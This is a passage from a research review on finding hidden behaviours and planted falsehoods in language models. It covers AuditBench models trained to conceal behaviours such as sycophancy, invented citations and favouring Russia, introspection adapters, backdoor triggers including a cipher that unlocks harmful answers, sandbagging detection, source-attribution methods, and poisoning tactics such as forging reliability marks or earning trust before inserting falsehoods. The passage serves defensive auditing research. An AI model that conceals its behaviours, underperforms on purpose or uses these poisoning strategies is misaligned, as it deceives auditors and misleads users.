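The main test used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B built to compare methods of finding hidden behaviours. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. Many readily disclosed their behaviour at first, so the researchers trained them not to.

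An AI investigator questions each model, makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter, it succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examines a model's internals. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. That is a lenient standard, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to tell the correct description from the wrong ones.

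The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best of the other methods. For that method, another model writes the openings of many texts, and the audited model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This involves no questions about the model itself, but on models trained with synthetic documents it succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. Having a model continue texts may therefore be a good way to find material planted through documents, even if the model has no self-knowledge.

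The adapter's descriptions were more accurate for larger models. On new behaviours from the training categories, they were correct 37.7% of the time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% of the time for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so the improvement with size depended on the adapter.

Training on more categories helped less with unfamiliar models. As the number of categories rose from one to seven, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 64.4% on familiar kinds of behaviour, but only from 1.9% to about 10% on AuditBench, where it stopped improving after five categories.

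The adapters also tend to miss triggers. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests when the user wrote them in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine reported that they would answer harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers note that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models had never learned to write it.

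#### False reports

When an introspection adapter doesn't recognise a behaviour, it often invents one from its training. In one test, it claimed that a model was deliberately underperforming in 33.0% of responses from two models that did this, and in 15.8% of responses from similar models that did not. Suppose that one in ten models under audit deliberately underperforms. The probability that a model does so, given a single claim, is then

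0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

The claim nearly doubles the probability, but it is still much more likely to be false than true.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers was right. The adapter succeeded on every question for a model that slipped French phrases into its replies, and on none for a model that switched entirely to French after a trigger. Across all eight models, 59% of the responses described a behaviour that the model didn't have.

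The adapter's success also depended on how a behaviour had been trained. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed the fine-tuning settings for the model that inserted French phrases, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. An attacker can choose those settings, which the auditor may not know.

One of the models had learned to give confident false answers to trivia questions, such as naming Paris as the capital of Latvia. The introspection adapter identified this on only 8% of the questions. Kutsyk and Zieliński did much better by training a separate adapter for each model. They measured how the model's activations on its fine-tuning data differed from those on ordinary prompts, and kept this difference active while the model described itself. An automatic judge classed 420 of the trivia model's 500 responses as correct general descriptions of its behaviour. That number is probably too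 high, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications across the models. Over all eight models, the new method halved the rate of invented behaviours to 29%, but it needs the fine-tuning data.

A typical correct response from the trivia model was that it tended to give untrue answers to some questions. This warning is useful, but it doesn't identify which answers are false. A model with only one planted falsehood wouldn't have such a general tendency to report.

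### From behaviours to facts

Goel and colleagues came closer to testing planted facts. They wrote news headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and fine-tuned each model on 100 invented stories that were about one headline but never stated it. An adapter trained on thousands of these models could reconstruct the headline for new models, with average scores of 4.22 and 4.56 out of 5 on two base models. Without the adapter, the models scored 1, the lowest score.

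Models can therefore learn to report recently planted information in addition to behaviour. But the adapter trained to name hidden topics and the one trained on headlines were each almost useless for the other's task. Each model had also learned about only one event, so the adapter didn't have to find one suspicious claim among many new ones.

The test also did not require the model to judge whether the headline was true. A model trained on 100 accurate stories could report their headline just as easily, so an auditor would learn from the report what to check, but not whether it was false. Even so, the model did better than those in the earlier experiments with planted facts, which rarely named the false claim when told only that they had been trained on one.

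### Detection and resistance

All these methods start with a model that has already learned the planted material, and they help people find that material and sometimes remove it. None of the studies compares how much a self-aware model and an unaware copy absorb from the same poisoned data. The two defences from Shen and colleagues also don't rely on the aware model to resist its own trigger, since one retrains the poisoned model and the other uses a separate model to check prompts.

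Self-reports may also come too late to prevent learning. At five points during fine-tuning, Kutsyk and Zieliński examined the model that switches to French. They measured how well it had learned the backdoor as the difference between how often it used French with and without the trigger, where 1 means the trigger controls the behaviour perfectly. Their adapter found the behaviour on at most 8% of the questions while this difference was 0.26 or less, and on more than half once it reached 0.70. This is good evidence that the reports reflect what the model has learned and don't just repeat its training data, but it also means there was little to report until the backdoor was largely in place.

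Poison in pretraining data is a further difficulty because the base model already contains it when an auditor trains an adapter. The adapter might then treat the planted behaviour as normal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they planted the behaviours after training the adapter, the adapted models reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were in the base model from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, neither model reported its behaviour at all, so even these low rates could give an auditor a lead.

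## Training methods that teach models about sources

Self-reports can expose planted material only after a model has learned it. A model that learned less from unreliable sources during training could avoid some of the damage. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn less from such sources, at least in an artificial setting.

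### Learning from tagged statements

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on questions about famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, and the answer would be "queen". Separate documents defined the aliases, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers in the other documents, and those with the second never did. The tags had no prior meaning, so the model could learn which one was reliable only by combining information from different documents.

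In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model then answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning because the first stage, without being designed to, changed how much the model learned in the second.

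The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and even in an image classifier.

All the new definitions agreed with the test answers, so the second stage shows that the model learned less from true statements with the unreliable tag, but not that it would reject false ones. The researchers could not explain why definitions with a completely new tag did better on the direct questions than those with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, although definitions with the reliable tag did better when the researchers combined the two stages into one. Real web pages are also much messier than one-line definitions and rarely carry a mark that separates true from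 false so clearly.

### How a tag could change learning

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that example. If g_d is the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question by about

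change in error ≈ −η × (g_d · g_q)

Learning the definition also improves the answer when the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they are unrelated, the model can learn the definition's wording without answering any better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one.

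Training on small batches of examples is known to encourage such alignment. The effect weakened as the batches grew and nearly vanished when each step used all the data. But the model also did worse on everything else with large batches, so this supports the explanation only moderately.

Alternatively, the model may store both kinds of definition but later retrieve mainly the reliable ones. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe failed when the tag came before the alias and succeeded when the alias came first, but the training effect appeared with both word orders. A model can therefore learn more from one source than another without keeping a readable record of which source taught it a fact. This kind of protection would not require introspection, and it would not necessarily help the model report its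 sources accurately.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring a source's reliability from facts it learned earlier. The results fit this interpretation, but the gradient account could also explain them without such inference.

### Documents that look credible

Planted documents give a more realistic test. Slocum and colleagues found that famous names and institutions did not make their false documents more effective. They also had a model replace the technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. It is unclear whether the loss of apparent authority caused this drop, because the drop was largest on a test that itself used highly technical text, and the rewriting often made the documents more generic.

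Researchers revised poor documents that had contradictions, vague support for the claim and obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Fixing the contradictions and vague support helped much more than making the documents realistic.

These results are compatible with the tag experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first taught the model that one tag went with false statements, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever the model had already learned about real institutions. Slocum and colleagues' documents about a planted claim also all agreed with one another. A source's reputation might matter more when the training data contain conflicting accounts, which their experiment did not test.

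Some developers already add source information to pretraining data to speed up learning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and omitting it for the rest. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that such labels do help if they are fine-grained. Faster learning doesn't show that a model absorbed fewer false claims from unreliable sites, but these methods do supply the source markers a model would need to learn which sites to trust.

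#### Training models to weigh sources in the prompt

Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses the sources named in its prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

preference for A = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

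Most models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. A fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, even for types of source not in the training data.

Keeping those preferences is useful only if they favor reliable sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models were close to chance at giving more weight to reliable sources. The models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability, though neither had much influence. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at judging sources.

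Training can also make a model trust uninformative sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a small transformer equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. The model came to favour the answers of both, although it still responded more strongly to the informative one.

### Training models to cite what they learned

Source-aware training instead aims to let a model name the document that taught it a fact. Khalifa and colleagues tested it on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using 100,000 synthetic documents with facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it. The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on the documents and identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half.

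Putting the identifier once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence added about 80% more training tokens, and the model's first choice of citation was then right for 47.3% of its correct answers. With random numbers as identifiers, the figure fell to 39.8%, so meaningful identifiers were easier to learn but not essential. Another version used fewer training tokens by putting the identifier only at the end and had the model write out the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked reasonably well, but made every answer longer.

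Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents in *CitePretrain* and used the documents' titles as identifiers. Their method, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of synthetic training text. The first contains questions about a named document, which teach the model to recall facts from a title. The second combines facts from several documents and cites each document, which teaches the model to recall a title from a fact. Training in both directions helps get around the reversal curse.

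The table gives citation precision for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is the share of its citations that were correct:

| Documents | Title at the end | Title after each fact | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.9% | 11.2% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| New, invented documents | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% |

Repeating the identifier, which had worked on the synthetic biographies, barely helped on real documents. Active Indexing did much better, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. It also required 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, about seven times the size of the original collection. Once trained, the model can cite without searching, whereas a comparable system that retrieves documents needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

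In a test on the invented documents alone, the model's precision was 55.9% when the right title closely resembled the answer and still about 40% when many other titles resembled it more, so the model had learned to do more than guess a plausible title. Accuracy was still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the size of the original collection.

#### Whether these methods were tested on poison

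Neither study's main experiments included poisoned sources. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, each fact appeared in only one document, so sources never contradicted each other. Huang and colleagues trained their model on invented documents, but these supplied new information rather than false claims that competed with true ones.

Their scoring would also miss an important failure, because a model could score perfectly by repeating a false claim and citing the page that makes it. For long answers, a citation counts as correct if the document supports the statement, whether or not the model learned the statement there. For short answers, the citation has to match the document used to write the question.

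Khalifa and colleagues suggest reducing this drawback by giving identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. This could backfire with poisoned data, because both methods prevent invented citations by letting the model cite only identifiers that exist in the collection. If a poisoned page had no identifier, a model that had to cite a source for the page's false claim could only cite a reliable one.

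### Searching the training data for a match

An outside tool can look for the source of an answer without the model's help. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. To remove common phrases, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps 23 stretches for a response of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks the documents by how many relevant words they share with the question and response. The user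 can also see the original address of most web pages.

Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document did not necessarily cause the response and does not necessarily support it. Some matches are coincidences. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched another open training collection for the answers to 3,610 questions. They found the right words for 73.9% of the questions, but a second model judged that the text answered the question for only 66.2%. For example, "Rihanna", the answer to a question about whom a Justin Bieber song describes, appeared in a passage about Icelandic musicians. Text matching can also miss a real cause, because a model may learn a claim from a page that expresses it in different words.

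Here, a document causes an answer if a model trained without it would have answered differently. Retraining a large model for every document is impractical, so researchers use approximations. *LoRIF* (2026) compares these methods by training the model for one more step on the documents each method retrieves and checking whether the original answer becomes more probable. On OLMo-3-7B, a similarity-based method found texts that looked more relevant than those found by a gradient-based one, but texts that looked relevant did not necessarily affect the answer.

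*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests data attribution methods on invented facts, so the true source is known. It adds irrelevant documents that imitate the wording of the question, which can mislead methods that rely on shared words. Many methods average their scores over a whole document, which dilutes the scores of the few tokens that state the fact. The share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when methods used only the highest-scoring tokens and a different gradient calculation.

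### One false claim on 200 pages

Suppose the training data contain 200 pages from one publisher's website that give the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F, and 50 genuine pages that give 350°F. By the simple frequency argument used earlier, the model would give the false answer a probability of 200/250, or 80%, even though all 200 pages come from one source. Gu and colleagues found that their larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five, which suggests how much repeating a claim can help a model learn it.

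Implicit meta-learning might reduce the effect if every page carried the site's name and other training text had often contradicted the site. A publisher with a bad record could avoid this by choosing a new name.

A model trained with Active Indexing could cite one of the 200 pages. The reader could then check that page, but its title might not show who published it. If the model cited a page at random each time, ten answers to the same question would cite ten different titles about 80% of the time, and a reader could mistake them for ten independent sources. Including the publisher's name in each identifier would prevent this mistake.

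OLMoTrace would do better if the model repeated the publisher's wording, because it could show ten pages with the same domain name, which would make the single origin obvious. But if five fact-checking pages had quoted the same sentence to reject it, 205 pages would match, and a random ten would include none of the five about 78% of the time. If the model used its own wording, OLMoTrace might not find the pages at all.

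Even a perfect measure of cause could mislead if it were applied to one page at a time, because each false page would look almost irrelevant even though together they caused the false belief. Removing one of the 200 false pages would lower the probability of 450°F only from 80% to 79.9% (199/249), while removing all of them would lower it to zero.

Another option is to group copies of the same report before a model learns from them. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that keeps learning from news, with a second model judging which claims to accept. They inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the judge only one report from each group of detected copies. With phi4 as the judge, grouping cut the share of false claims accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewritten ones, but the share was still 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Grouping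 also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points with phi4 as the judge and by 10 with Llama 3.2. It can't detect publishers who coordinate on a false claim without copying each other. Copying alone also doesn't indicate an attack, since nearly 19% of the articles in a large news sample closely matched one from another outlet.

### Forged marks of reliability

If a model learns more from sources with a certain mark, an attacker has a reason to obtain that mark. In one experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their reliable tag right for 95% of aliases and their unreliable tag wrong for 95%. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though other training documents contradicted the false definitions.

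The simplest way to forge a source's mark is to copy it, and an attacker can easily add a byline, a logo's text or a statement of accuracy to a page. A domain name that the developer records while collecting the page is harder to fake, because the attacker would need access to the real site. But a public comment on a reputable page would carry that page's domain name, and comments are one way poisoned text could reach pretraining data.

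An attacker can also earn the mark by making accurate reports first. Under the rule given earlier for updating on a source's record, 99 correct reports and no incorrect ones multiply the odds of the next claim by 100. A false claim that started with a 2% probability would rise to about 67%. The attack would work even though the learner had judged the source's past correctly, because the source had been accurate until then.

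An attacker may be able to mislead a model just by claiming in the prompt that a source is reliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested wrong answers attributed to sources with different stated success rates. As the stated rate rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma went from adopting the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, and Claude went from 2.6% to 20.3%. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to follow a false answer presented as the official result of a lookup tool.

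Famous names don't always make models more likely to accept a claim. When Metales and colleagues attributed three copies of a false report to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, none of their four models accepted more of the claims. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the stated success rates in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, adopting the wrong answer 7.4% of the time at the lowest rate and 9.6% at the highest. A forged success rate is therefore less useful to an attacker, but a model that ignores such figures would also gain little from a source that is right 90% of the time.
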